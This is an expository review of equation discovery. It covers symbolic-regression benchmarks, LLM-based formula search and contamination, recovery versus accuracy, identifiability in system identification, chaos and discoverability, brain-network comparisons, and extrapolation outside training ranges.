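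Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested five programs with their default settings and added ordinary linear regression as a baseline. Gplearn and Operon use genetic programming, as PySR does. For each problem, DSR trains a small neural network to write formulas. E2E is a transformer trained in advance on synthetic examples to turn data directly into a formula.

| Program | Recovered | Jaccard index | Edits needed to reach the truth |
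|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 29% | 0.49 | 13.4 |
| gplearn | 5% | 0.27 | 45.2 |
| DSR | 0% | 0.28 | 17.6 |
| E2E | 0% | 0.17 | 30.4 |
| Operon | 0% | 0.13 | 37.0 |
| Linear regression | 0% | 0.25 | 14.6 |

The linear baseline cannot represent most of these formulas, yet its Jaccard index nearly matches DSR's and its edit distance is better than that of every program except PySR. It scores well because its formulas are short, whereas a long wrong formula contains many subexpressions that the true one lacks, and each of them worsens the score. Besides PySR, only gplearn recovered any formulas, and it has the worst edit distance. PySR leads on all three measures, but among the other programs, those with better partial scores do not reliably recover more formulas.

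PySR's average score of 0.49 includes the formulas it got right, so it isn't good evidence for Kahlmeyer and colleagues' interpretation that even the wrong formulas contain half of the right parts. If each correct formula scored 1, the wrong ones averaged only about 0.28, barely above the linear baseline. PySR seems to either find a formula or miss it almost completely. It did much better on short formulas, recovering nearly all the public Feynman formulas with one to three operations and almost none with more than 13.

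Kahlmeyer and colleagues conclude that finding exact equations reliably remains "a largely unsolved problem". Their table supports this for the programs it includes, but none of those programs use a language model.

### Formulas that the model already knows

Language models need a different kind of test because they may have seen the answers. The Feynman formulas are in textbooks and all over the internet. When Shojaee and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, try to find 100 of them, the error dropped sharply within the first few attempts, which looks more like recall than gradual search.

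LLM-SRBench guards against this in two ways across its 239 problems. For 111 of them, Shojaee and colleagues solved a Feynman formula for a different variable. For example, where textbooks give the energy E = ½mv², a problem might ask for the speed v = √(2E/m). They left out any problem that a model could solve without data. The other 128 problems mix familiar terms with invented ones. A chemical reaction rate, for example, might combine the standard −kA with a new term such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴). GPT-4o suggested the new terms and checked that they were new, and two experts judged whether the results were plausible.

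The best system recovered 31.5% of the rearranged formulas. On the problems with invented terms, the best score ranged from 9.9% in physics to 28.1% in materials science. All these results came from models that are now old and were small or cheap even then. The lowest scores are the least certain, because GPT-4o's judgments differed from those of human judges in 5.4% of the 130 cases the humans checked, and that matters much more for a score of 9.9% than for one of 31.5%.

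Rearranging a formula does not fully hide it from a language model. GPT-4o-mini recovered 7.2% of the rearranged formulas without seeing any data. *SR-SCIENTIST* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2025) left this part of the benchmark out of its tests because nearly half of the problems reached a very small error in the first round. *A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also supports this. Llama-3.1-8B solved 34% of the rearranged problems to within 1% when simply asked for a formula, and the full search system solved 41%. On chemistry problems with invented terms, Llama alone solved 3% and the full system solved 32%.

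Later papers report higher scores on the problems with invented terms, but mostly for predictive accuracy. Zhao and colleagues' system predicted to within 1% on 48.3% of these problems, averaged over the four sciences. Xia and colleagues reached 63.6% with a larger model, but only 7.0% of its formulas matched the true equation, so at most one in nine of the accurate formulas was right.

### Accuracy or recovery?

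The same gap appears without language models. In *MOSAIC-SR*, Zheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 programs on 120 physics formulas with realistic ranges for the variables. They called a formula accurate if it explained more than 99.9% of the variance in new data, and they checked recovery with SRBench's procedure. Some of the results, including those for PySR, come from an earlier study.

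| Program | 30 easy formulas: accurate | 30 easy formulas: recovered | 50 hard formulas: accurate | 50 hard formulas: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBP-GP | 87.3% | 8.0% | 56.0% | 0% |
| PySR | 66.7% | 60.0% | 38.0% | 4.0% |
| MOSAIC-SR | 96.7% | 84.7% | 53.2% | 34.8% |

SBP-GP, another genetic programming method, was the most accurate program on the hard formulas but recovered none of them. Anyone choosing a program to find laws would have picked the wrong one by judging on accuracy alone.

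MOSAIC-SR, Zheng and colleagues' own program, uses a transformer to sketch several possible formulas and then repairs them by local search. Finally, it sets tiny constants to zero and replaces numbers close to known physical constants with those constants. That last step suits a physics benchmark and may help less elsewhere. But it probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, because MOSAIC-SR also had the highest recovery rate on six other collections. In one collection of 12 formulas, both MOSAIC-SR and PySR were accurate on 11, but MOSAIC-SR recovered nine of the formulas and PySR recovered one.

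Irrelevant input variables widen the gap further. When the data for the easy formulas included one to three of them, PySR's recovery rate fell from 60% to 20%, and MOSAIC-SR's from 84.7% to 74%.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues want recovery to be the main measure. They argue that a program that reliably finds known laws is the most credible tool for finding unknown ones, and that an accurate formula can still omit a scientifically important term. For example, when x is large, slightly noisy data cannot be used to distinguish x² from x² + log x. Their argument depends on undiscovered laws resembling the formulas in the benchmark, which nobody can check in advance.

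Xie and colleagues put prediction first for two reasons. Real problems seldom come with a known formula, and quite different formulas can make almost the same predictions when data are limited and noisy. The first reason explains why one cannot score recovery on real problems, but it is a weak reason to leave recovery out of a benchmark, where the answers are known. The second reason is better, because a strict score can penalize a program for failing to guess something the data don't determine.

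Their own application shows what is lost without an answer key. They looked for a formula that predicts how many charging cycles a lithium-ion battery will last, N, from d, a measure in ampere-hours of how far its discharge curve shifts between cycles 10 and 100:

log₁₀ N = 3.208 − 9.535d + 4.475|0.0411 − d|

Each extra 0.01 of shift shortens the predicted life by about 28% up to a shift of 0.0411, and by only about 11% beyond it. Xie and colleagues interpret this kink as a boundary between mild and severe early wear. The formula explained 83% of the variance in the logarithm of battery life for 40 new batteries. But a curve that flattens gradually might predict battery life equally well, and neither the accuracy nor the plausibility of the formula rules that out.

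When the correct formula is unknown, an experiment can sometimes test the one that was found. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026) looked for a formula that predicts how strongly an enzyme pauses while it copies DNA into RNA. In the formula they found, methylation, a chemical marking on the DNA, lowers the predicted pausing. They then removed much of the methylation from human cancer cells, and the pauses became stronger and more frequent, as the formula implied. This supports the sign of one effect but leaves the rest of the formula untested, which fits their description of it as an "interpretable approximation".

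They also tested the method on a simulated tumour with known equations. Of 25 runs, 12 found the same six true terms. The other 13 replaced the growth term x log x with a mixture of √x and log x. Those 13 would count as failures under a strict score, although they contained the correct terms for the effects of the drug and the radiation.

Peng and colleagues take a middle course by sorting formulas into three grades. An exact formula is algebraically equivalent to the truth once its constants have been matched. A formula with negligible extra terms contains the truth plus additions that never exceed a thousandth of the target's standard deviation on the training data. Everything else counts as not recovered. They applied the grades to 12 of the LLM-SRBench problems with invented terms, running each system once per problem:

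| System | Exact | Negligible extra terms | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticEvolve | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| SR-Scientist | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| LLM-SR | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| PySR | 1 | 0 | 11 |

These figures are much higher than the 7% that Xia and colleagues reported for their own system, SR-Scientist. Peng and colleagues used a newer model and chose problems of medium length in which leaving out any true term would noticeably increase the error. With only 12 problems and single runs, the table gives little evidence about small differences between systems.

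The middle grade is useful because an extra term can be harmless and even have an explanation. For the population law with the sine, SR-Scientist found the right formula but replaced t with t − sin(κ(t − 1))/κ, where κ is about 532. This tiny correction compensates for rounding in the stored times. An all-or-nothing test would grade this answer the same as a completely wrong one. However, a term that is negligible over the range of the training data may grow large outside it.

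The grades also show, as a plain success rate would not, that AgenticEvolve had found an exact formula for 11 of the 12 problems but in five cases the final selection picked a version with extra terms. The selection used the PySR rule described above, which discards any formula whose error is more than 1.5 times the smallest. When data contain almost no noise, a term that only fits rounding errors can lower an already tiny error by more than a third, and the rule then discards the exact formula before comparing lengths.

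In the three materials-science problems, even a perfect search and selection rule could not have found the full law. Temperature and strain rose together along the same straight line in all the data, so their effects could not be separated. Peng and colleagues therefore graded these answers against a reduced version of the law, which describes the material only along that line.

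## When do observations allow only one model?

Even a long, noiseless recording may not be enough to determine the true law, as in the materials-science problems at the end of the previous section. A model is identifiable when no other model in the allowed class is consistent with the possible observations. Control engineers have studied identifiability for decades, and when a machine's model is not identifiable, they can often make it so by changing the machine's inputs and recording again.

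### How engineers identify a system

Ljung credits the engineer Lotfi Zadeh with coining the term "system identification" in 1956. Åström and Eykhoff (1970), in *System Identification, a Survey*, classified the methods by the class of models, the class of input signals and the criterion for a good fit. In the journal version, which Åström and Eykhoff published in 1971 as *System Identification*, they added that the choice of model depends on its purpose and on what the engineer already knows. The work goes roughly like this:

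1. Choose a model class. Ljung's example is a heater in a tank of water. A linear model that predicts the temperature from the voltage will fail, because the heat depends on the square of the voltage. A linear model with the squared voltage as its input has a better chance.
2. Excite the system by varying its input, and record the output.
3. Fit the model to the recording.
4. Validate it on fresh data, where the error is usually larger. For d adjustable parameters and N measurements, Ljung gives an approximate ratio of (1 + d/N)/(1 − d/N). With 20 parameters and 100 measurements, the squared error grows by half.
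5. Test the residuals, which are the differences between the measured and predicted outputs. If they still depend on past inputs, the model has missed part of the system's response.

*Model Structure Selection and Model Validation*, a chapter of Ljung's textbook, describes the first step, choosing a class of models, as the most crucial. Fitting then produces a model from that class, perhaps the best one available, but the engineer still has to check whether it is good enough.

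The residual test can help with that. Suppose a machine's output y depends on its last two inputs and on noise with a standard deviation of 0.5:

y(t) = u(t−1) + 0.5u(t−2) + e(t)

An engineer feeds a system 400 independent random inputs with a standard deviation of 1, then fits a model that contains only u(t−1). The model explains about 67% of the variance on both old and fresh data. Its residuals have a correlation of about 0.71 with u(t−2), the input two steps earlier. If the two were unrelated, a correlation beyond ±0.1 would occur only about one time in twenty. The engineer, who might otherwise have blamed noise for the unexplained variance, therefore learns that the model is missing a u(t−2) term.

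This works because the engineer chose the inputs independently of the noise. If a controller sets the inputs in response to earlier outputs, noise can affect both the inputs and the residuals, so a correlation between them may have another cause.

### Inputs that reveal every parameter

The engineer cannot identify the same machine if the input is held constant. The last two inputs are then equal, and any two coefficients that add up to 1.5 fit equally well. If the input alternates between 1 and −1, the last two inputs always have opposite signs, and a model with 0.5u(t−1) alone fits as well as the true one. Neither the residual test nor new data recorded in the same way would show that these models are wrong.

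An input is persistently exciting when it varies enough to determine every parameter. To check this, the engineer builds a matrix Φ with a row for each moment and a column for each regressor, here u(t−1) and u(t−2). The matrix must have full column rank, meaning that no column is a linear combination of the others, and must keep it as the recording continues. A constant input makes the two columns identical, so the rank is 1 instead of 2. A sine wave with one frequency is enough for two coefficients, and each additional frequency allows two more.

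Even full rank may not be enough in practice. Suppose the input stays near 1, with random variations of only 0.05. The columns now differ slightly, so the rank is 2. Ljung describes how to calculate the smallest possible standard error of any unbiased estimate from the inverse of the information matrix, which here is ΦᵀΦ divided by the noise variance. With 400 fully random inputs, that minimum is 0.025 for each coefficient. With the nearly constant input it is about 0.35, too large to distinguish coefficients of 1 and 0.5 from 0.75 and 0.75. The engineer could still estimate their sum with a standard error of about 0.025.

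A model is structurally identifiable if noise-free recordings, with any inputs the engineer chooses, would determine every parameter. It is practically identifiable if the data at hand determine the parameters precisely enough. The two-coefficient machine is always structurally identifiable, but it is not practically identifiable when the input hardly varies. The model y = abu is neither, because doubling a and halving b leaves y unchanged.

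When a program can't find the parameters, the model may still be identifiable. Ljung's example is the Michaelis–Menten equation, which describes reactions controlled by enzymes:

dy/dt = θ₁y/(θ₂ + y) − y + u

A program that adjusts θ₁ and θ₂ until a simulation matches the recording can get stuck at many wrong values, and it finds the right ones only if it starts close to them. But multiplying both sides by θ₂ + y and rearranging gives

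y(dy/dt) + y² − uy = θ₁y + θ₂(u − dy/dt − y)

Now θ₁ and θ₂ are ordinary regression coefficients, and least squares finds them directly. Ljung and Glad showed in 1994 that the same kind of algebra works for any globally identifiable model. However, the calculations can become unmanageable for large models, and noise can bias the result.

### The same system in other coordinates

Some ambiguities are harmless. A linear state-space model describes a system through a list of internal variables, x, which the engineer may not be able to measure:

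dx/dt = Ax + Bu,  y = Cx

Here u is the input, y is the output, and A, B and C are matrices. If we describe the state x by z = Tx instead, where T is any invertible matrix, the matrices become TAT⁻¹, TB and CT⁻¹, but every input still produces the same output. We therefore can't determine which version is inside the machine by experimenting on inputs and outputs alone.

The dying oscillation from the first section shows how different the versions can look. Suppose an engineer records only x:

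| State variables | Equations | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | dx/dt = −0.1x + 2y; dy/dt = −2x − 0.1y | 4 |
| x and q = x + y | dx/dt = −2.1x + 2q; dq/dt = −4x + 1.9q | 4 |
| x and v = dx/dt | dx/dt = v; dv/dt = −4.01x − 0.2v | 3 |

All three predict the same x at all times, so engineers treat them as one equivalence class and compare its invariants, the properties that stay the same when the coordinates change. One invariant is the set of eigenvalues of A, here −0.1 ± 2i, so the oscillation decays at a rate of 0.1 and has an angular frequency of 2 radians per unit of time. Another is the output's response to a brief pulse.

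Changing coordinates can change both the number of terms in an equation and its support, meaning which terms have nonzero coefficients. Recovering the support therefore makes sense only once the coordinates are fixed. In the test by Brunton and colleagues, the measurements fixed them, because SINDy received both x and y.

Engineers who want physical parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, must also determine the coordinates. Ljung describes a method that starts from a fitted A, B and C and searches for the physical parameters and T together. Fitting the physical parameters directly from a random start often fails. For linear models with three state variables and six physical parameters, it reached the best fit in at most 18% of attempts.

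### Rival laws with identical data

Other ambiguities matter because the rival models disagree about what would happen elsewhere. A harmonic oscillator without friction obeys dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x, so the point (x, y) travels around a circle. Suppose that all the observations come from the circle of radius 1, and consider this rival:

dx/dt = y + (x² + y² − 1)x

dy/dt = −x + (x² + y² − 1)y

On the circle, x² + y² equals 1, so the added terms are zero and the two laws agree exactly. At the point (2, 0), the true velocity is (0, −2), but the rival gives (6, −2). The laws disagree even close to the circle. If something pushed a point moving on the circle out to a radius of 1.1, it would keep circling at that radius under the true law but fly off to infinity in less than one unit of time under the rival.

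A second recording, at radius 2, rules out this rival but not one with the added factor (x² + y² − 1)(x² + y² − 4), which is zero on both circles. Some rival will fit all the recordings, however many circles the researcher records.

Whether these rivals matter depends on the allowed class of models. If the library contains only x and y, one circle determines every coefficient. If it also contains a constant and squares, one circle is not enough, because x² + y² − 1 is always zero on that circle, so the columns are no longer independent. With every product up to the third degree, two circles are enough. A method that prefers few terms may well return the true law from one circle, but only because of that preference, since both laws fit the data equally well.

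Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, turned this reasoning into a general test. If two laws fit the same data, their difference is zero at every observed point. A law is therefore unique exactly when the allowed class contains no function, apart from zero itself, that is zero on all the data. What this requires depends on the class. The "features" here are the quantities that may appear in the equation, such as a wave's height and slope:

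| Allowed laws | Condition for a unique law |
|---|---|
| Linear | No feature is a linear combination of the others |
| Polynomial | No polynomial in the features, except zero, is zero throughout the data |
| Continuous | The observed features come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of values |

Scholl and colleagues illustrate the problem with a solitary wave that keeps its shape as it travels. Its height at position x and time t is

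u(t, x) = (c/2) sech²(½√c (x − ct − a))

where c is its speed, a is its starting position and sech is a bell-shaped function. This wave solves the Korteweg–De Vries equation, a model of waves in shallow water:

uₜ = −6u uₓ − uₓₓₓ

The subscripts stand for derivatives with respect to time or position. But anything that moves at speed c without changing shape also obeys

uₜ = −c uₓ

Every weighted average of the two right-hand sides also gives an equation that fits the wave perfectly, so infinitely many equations fit it. A program that prefers short equations would choose the second of the original two.

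If the researcher allows only linear equations in u and its first three derivatives with respect to position, the second equation is the only one that fits, but it is still wrong if the wave came from shallow water. Uniqueness within a class is therefore no evidence that the class contains the true law. Observing a second wave of a different height would help more than restricting the class. Under the Korteweg–De Vries equation, waves with heights of 1 and 2 travel at speeds of 2 and 4, whereas under the linear equation all waves travel at the same speed.

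Noise makes uniqueness harder to check. In *Robust Identifiability for Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok (2024) divide the smallest singular value of the feature matrix by the largest. The ratio is zero when the columns are dependent, but noise makes it positive, so dependent columns can look independent. They use calculated thresholds to classify each case as unique, not unique or undecidable. In tests on linear equations, they could identify unique laws until the noise level reached 10⁻¹, but non-unique ones only up to about 10⁻⁵. For nonlinear equations, where they had to estimate more derivatives, the limits were about 10⁻⁶ for unique laws and 10⁻⁹ for non-unique ones. Few real instruments are that precise, so this test will seldom show that a nonlinear law is not unique.

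A method can be guaranteed to find a law that fits the data without being guaranteed to find the true one. *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data* (Morina, Scholl and Holler, 2026) proves that as the measurements become complete and noiseless, its method recovers a law that fits, with a preference for simple ones. Its proof that the method recovers the true law needs an additional identifiability condition. The paper also cites a recent finding that sparse linear systems, unlike dense ones, have a real chance of being unidentifiable. If two variables happen to stay constant, for example, nobody can tell which of them drives a third. So the sparsity that helps SINDy search can also make its data less informative.

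### Does discovery require chaos?

Unlike an engineer, who can choose new inputs, an astronomer may have only one recording of a system. *When Is a System Discoverable from Data? Discovery Requires Chaos* (Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues, 2025) studies what can be learned from a single trajectory. It defines a law as discoverable within a class if the law has at least one trajectory that no other law in the class fits.

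Their first theorem covers all continuous laws on a given region. A law is discoverable from one trajectory if and only if it is topologically transitive, which for these systems means that some trajectory comes arbitrarily close to every point of the region. If a trajectory never enters some small ball, changing the law inside that ball doesn't affect the observations. If the trajectory comes arbitrarily close to every point, two continuous laws that agree along it must agree throughout the region.

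Chaotic systems explore thoroughly enough to meet the theorem's requirement, but so do some non-chaotic ones. For example, a point that circles a doughnut in both directions, at speeds whose ratio is irrational, eventually comes close to every point on the surface. Its motion is still regular, and two such points that start close together stay close.

Trajectories of the Lorenz system settle onto a thin, butterfly-shaped attractor, so none comes close to every point in three-dimensional space. A continuous law that matches the motion on the attractor could do anything elsewhere. Shumaylov and colleagues therefore consider only analytic laws, which a power series describes around every point. Polynomials, sines and exponentials are all analytic. In three dimensions, an analytic function that isn't zero everywhere can be zero only on a set of dimension two or less. The Lorenz attractor is a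 fractal with a dimension of about 2.06, slightly too large to fit inside such a set. Adding any nonzero analytic function to the Lorenz equations would change the motion on the attractor, so the system is discoverable among analytic laws.

They also bound the error of least squares on noisy data from a chaotic system, assuming a finite library and fast enough mixing. One part of the bound shrinks as the recording gets longer, but the part caused by noise does not. Klishin and colleagues likewise found that more data can't make up for noisy measurements.

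Conservation laws prevent discovery for the same reason the circles did. If a system's energy H stays at the value E, then H − E is zero along the whole trajectory, so adding it to any of the equations doesn't change the observed trajectory. With any finite number of trajectories, the product of their H − E factors is zero on all of them, and adding that product gives a rival model that fits them equally well. This problem affects even some systems that physicists call chaotic, such as a frictionless double pendulum. Shumaylov and colleagues argue that these systems are chaotic only within a surface of constant energy, not in the full space of positions and momenta.

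Conversely, some analytic laws are discoverable without chaos. In one of the paper's examples, a point spirals into the origin, like the dying oscillation in the first section. The spiral crosses every line through the origin infinitely often, ever closer to the centre, and an analytic function that is zero at all those crossings must be zero everywhere. A little friction therefore makes the oscillator discoverable. For analytic laws, chaos in the usual sense is neither necessary nor sufficient, so the subtitle overstates what the theorems prove.

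Prior knowledge can restore uniqueness to a system that conserves energy, but it has to be the right knowledge. For the frictionless oscillator, it isn't enough to know that x² + y² never changes. The point might circle faster at larger radii, for instance with velocity (x² + y²)(y, −x), which matches the true law on the unit circle but is four times too fast at radius 2. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that either of two stronger assumptions is enough:

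- The velocity is always at right angles to the position, and the speed always equals the distance from the origin. This leaves only clockwise and anticlockwise rotation, and any trajectory away from the origin shows which is correct.
- The velocity is always at right angles to the position, and the law's matrix of partial derivatives is skew-symmetric (swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign). In two dimensions, the second condition alone reduces the law to dx/dt = a + ky and dy/dt = b − kx, and one circle determines the three numbers.

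Both assumptions come close to specifying the answer in advance. For a less familiar system, a researcher would need independent reasons to believe assumptions that specific.

The paper's main experiment uses Lorenz-96, a toy model of the atmosphere with 40 variables that becomes chaotic when a forcing parameter exceeds about 4.2. Shumaylov and colleagues fitted equations to simulated trajectories and tested them in a region somewhat larger than the one the data covered. The fitted equations worked there only when the system was chaotic and the recording was long enough. But the researchers discarded the first 5,000 time units of every run, which included the system's approach to its settled motion. That early motion is often the most informative part of a non-chaotic recording, as it was in the fluid example from the first section. The experiment therefore supports only the narrower conclusion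 that settled motion without chaos contains too little information to determine the equations.

They also tried the Hénon–Heiles system, a model of a star moving through a galaxy, which conserves energy. The error in the larger region never fell below about 90%, however long the recording. This was partly because the library contained every product of the variables up to the fourth degree. The energy H is a third-degree polynomial that keeps a constant value E during a recording, so the library could also express rival laws that add multiples of H − E, which is zero throughout the recording. A library that stopped at the second degree would have excluded these rivals and still contained the true law. The fit also used ridge regression, which tends to spread weight over interchangeable terms, so a sparse method might have done better.

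The theorems give a good reason to be careful with benchmarks. All 70 systems that Kaptanoglu and colleagues used are chaotic, and Shumaylov and colleagues write that benchmarks in this field consist mostly of such systems. Chaotic trajectories cover a wide range of states even when no one varies the input, so the data usually determine the law. High scores on these systems show that a method can find the law when only one fits, but not how it behaves when several do. Several laws fit in many practical applications, because engineers design machines to be stable and predictable. A method can score well on the benchmark and then, for a motor running at constant speed, return a wrong equation without signalling any uncertainty. The remedy for the motor is persistent excitation, which means varying the input on purpose.

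### When the brain is a known network

Neuroscientists face a version of this problem when they use artificial networks as models of the brain. They show the same images to an animal and to several networks, and prefer the network whose activations best predict the responses of the recorded neurons. Some researchers then draw conclusions about the brain's wiring, for example that it relies on recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into the computation.

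Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested whether this comparison can identify the right architecture. They replaced the brain with a known network, the target, and compared it with six candidates: three convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across an image), one recurrent network, one transformer and one MLP-Mixer (which alternates between mixing information across image patches and across features). One candidate always had the same architecture as the target. It was an exact copy when the target was the MLP-Mixer, and otherwise it had been trained on the same data from a different random start. There was no measurement noise, so the test was much easier than any real experiment.

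In the standard method, a linear regression predicts the responses of each of 3,000 units in a layer of the target from the candidate's activations. The score is the median correlation between predicted and actual responses. The correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored higher for several layers of three of the targets. When the target was ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the recurrent network CORnet-S scored highest for some layers, so a neuroscientist studying ResNet18 as if it were a brain would have wrongly concluded that it was recurrent.

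A second method, centred kernel alignment (CKA), measures whether the same pairs of images produce similar responses in both networks. It picked the right architecture every time, but some wrong candidates scored nearly as high, even when the right one was an exact copy. The margin grew when Han and colleagues used all of the target's units instead of a sample of 3,000. CKA may have done better because it treats fewer networks as equivalent. Its score stays the same when a layer's activations are rotated or all rescaled equally, whereas regression can combine a candidate's units in almost any linear way, which hides more differences between networks.

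Photographs and pictures of synthetic objects separated the candidates better than images of texture and noise, which the benchmark Brain-Score uses for the early visual areas. But the texture set had only 135 images, while each of the others had at least 3,000, so its size may explain part of the difference.

Real brains are unlikely to match any candidate exactly, so Han and colleagues also asked whether the scores could at least identify the general type of network. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, leaving out the exact architecture of each target. With CKA, the two types' scores did not differ significantly for 7 layers of the convolutional network ResNet34 and 7 layers of the transformer ViT-L/16. With regression, they did not differ significantly for 6 layers of ResNet34 and 1 layer of ViT-L/16. Scores also varied widely within each type,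 so a researcher who tested only a few networks could easily have picked the wrong type.

These results make scores against real brains hard to interpret. When Han and colleagues scored a range of networks against recordings from macaques, the standard deviation of the scores across networks was below 0.03 in three of the four visual areas. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted the macaque's neurons about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. Nobody thinks that a monkey's visual cortex is an AlexNet, so a score that high does not establish a close match.

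Han and colleagues recommend recording more neurons and using more natural images, but they doubt that the resulting better scores will be enough. They also suggest checking the anatomy directly, or designing images on which two architectures should respond differently. For example, distant parts of an image should not interact in a network with only local connections, but they can in a densely connected one. Interpretability researchers can run such experiments on a network whenever they like, though the results may not single out one circuit.

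## What does success outside the training range show?

For x between −0.5 and 0.5, sin x and x − x³/6 differ by less than 0.0003. Outside that range they separate, slowly at first:

| x | sin x | x − x³/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4794 | 0.4792 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.14 | −1.5 |

If the true function is sin x and a researcher has fitted the cubic to data from the narrow range, only data from outside that range will reveal the mistake, as with the pendulum. Even a measurement at x = 1, twice as far out as any of the data, would show an error of only 1%, which noise could easily hide. Extrapolation is therefore a harder test than prediction within the range, but how much harder depends on what changes and by how much.

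### New starting points, new parameters and new regimes

A researcher who has modelled a swinging pendulum could test the model outside its training range in three ways. Releasing the pendulum from a different angle changes the initial condition, lengthening the string changes a parameter of the law, and pushing the pendulum hard enough to go over the top produces a new regime, a different kind of motion. A new regime is usually the most demanding test, and changing the initial condition or a parameter is demanding mainly when it leads to a new regime.

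In many benchmark systems, a new starting point is a weak test. Trajectories of the Lorenz system in its usual setting all settle on one attractor, so a new trajectory soon behaves like the old ones. Other systems are multistable, meaning they have several attractors. For example, a ball rolling with friction between two hollows will come to rest in one or the other, depending on where it starts. The starting states that lead to an attractor are called its basin.

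Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, asked whether a model trained in one basin can predict the motion in another. They found that the answer depends on what the model assumes about the form of the law. If SINDy's library contains the right terms, one trajectory from one basin normally determines the law everywhere. The exceptions are trajectories that satisfy an algebraic equation, like the circles in the previous section. A black-box model, such as a recurrent neural network, assumes almost nothing about the law's form. For such models, they proved that under a mild condition on the motion in the unseen region, infinitely many smooth laws fit the observed basins perfectly but are wrong elsewhere by at least some fixed amount.

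The theorem shows that the data don't determine which model is right, but not that training will produce a wrong one. Göring and colleagues tested this on the Duffing system, which behaves much like the ball with two hollows. They trained three common kinds of black-box model on four trajectories from one basin, 50 times each, and all three kinds failed to reproduce the second basin properly. More data from the first basin didn't help, but training on data from both basins quickly did. The networks were also flexible enough to represent the whole system. When the researchers took 20 networks that already reproduced both basins and continued training them on only one, the error in that basin hardly changed, but the error in the other rose about twentyfold.

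SINDy reproduced both basins of the Duffing equation from data in one basin, but only when its library included the equation's cubic term. Without that term, the fitted law was at best locally correct.

In a chaotic system, even a perfect model would soon fail a point-by-point comparison, so Göring and colleagues compared how much time the true and simulated trajectories spend in each part of the state space. They separately scored whether the attractors lie in the same places and have similar stability.

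### Predicting a tipping point

The 28 in the Lorenz equations is the value of ρ, a parameter that represents the strength of the heating. At low values of ρ the system settles at one of two resting points, and at a value between 24 and 25 it becomes chaotic. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, trained neural networks on 16 values of ρ from 5 to 22.5, none of which produce chaos, and tested them on values up to 35.

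They used a single network for all the settings, with weights

θ = θ_c + l θ_v

where θ_c and θ_v are the same for every setting and l is a number learned separately for each one. To predict an unseen setting, the researchers fitted a simple curve to l as a function of ρ, extended the curve to the new ρ and ran the network with the resulting weights. Earlier networks of this type extrapolated badly, and Trede and colleagues traced much of the failure to two causes:

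- In the Lorenz equations ρ appears in only one term, but l can change every weight in the network. Small spurious effects do little harm within the training range and then grow in proportion to the parameter. A penalty similar to the lasso's, combined with a limit on how many independent ways the weights can vary, suppresses them.
- The resting points move in proportion to √(ρ − 1), while ρ enters the local rates of growth and decay linearly. A single l cannot follow both patterns far outside the training range. "Feature splitting" gives the network one number for the positions and another for the rates.

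At ρ = 29, a network with the first remedy was chaotic, like the true system, while one without it settled at a resting point. The second remedy mattered more for the Selkov system, a two-variable model of how cells break down sugar. The researchers trained networks on values of a parameter b from 0.8 to 1.1, where the system comes to rest, and tested them on values down to 0.3. The true system oscillates when b is between about 0.42 and 0.79. With feature splitting, the networks predicted both where the oscillations start and where they end. The published diagrams show the best of ten runs for each design, but the median error outside the training range also fell clearly.

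These predictions are impressive because no training example was chaotic or kept oscillating. But they cover two small simulated systems whose parameters enter in the simple way the method assumes. Feature splitting alone was not enough for the Lorenz system, and adding the penalty brought no consistent benefit on the Selkov system. Networks that advance in fixed time steps also have an error that grows with the square of the parameter, so Trede and colleagues derived a formula for how far to trust them. The curve for l is also an extrapolation. Its shape was chosen from three candidates by how well each predicted held-back settings inside the training range.

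In both papers, an assumption about the form of the law determined whether the model succeeded outside the training range. The assumption was SINDy's library of candidate terms in the first paper and the limited role of the parameter in the second. The training data alone are consistent with many predictions outside that range, so success there is evidence for the assumption that selected the right one. It is much weaker evidence that every detail of the fitted model is correct.

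### When a wrong equation passes

Yang, Liu and Lai (2025), in *A unified framework for equation discovery and dynamic prediction of hysteretic systems*, tested equations for structures with hysteresis, where the force depends on past motion as well as the present position. A bent steel frame that doesn't spring all the way back is an example. Their equations contain a hidden variable, z, that carries this memory. In one simulated benchmark it obeys

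dz/dt = 50,000v − 800|v|z + 1,100v|z|

where v is the velocity. The researchers assumed the form of the equation of motion but not of this one, and recovered it by symbolic regression. When the data contained noise with 1% of the signal's power, they found

dz/dt = 43,574v − 727|v|z + 727v|z|

The terms are right, but the last coefficient is a third too small. Rescaling the hidden variable cannot explain this, because it would leave the last two coefficients unchanged.

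The training data came from a vibration that swept from 20 to 50 hertz. On a different vibration, a mixture of frequencies from 5 to 150 hertz, the equations predicted the displacement with an error of 3.3% of its range. When Yang and colleagues made that vibration 1.5 times as strong, the error was 3.2%. The equations extrapolate well by this test, but a large enough push would reveal an error that this increase did not. If something pushes the structure steadily in one direction from rest, v and z have the same sign. The last two terms of the recovered equation then cancel, so z grows in proportion to the displacement. In the true equation, those terms add up to 300v|z|, so z grows exponentially.

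A harder test used measurements from a three-storey frame on a shaking table, fitted with a device that changes its stiffness. Yang and colleagues trained on scaled recordings of one earthquake and tested on another. The error in displacement rose from 4.1% to 14.1%. An older sparse-regression method fitted the training displacements less well, with an error of 6.6%, but did about as well on the new earthquake, at 13.9%. The frame moved mostly to one side in the training data and mostly to the other in the test, which may explain part of the error. Nobody knows the true equation for this frame, so we can't tell whether the formula has the wrong terms or only imprecise coefficients.

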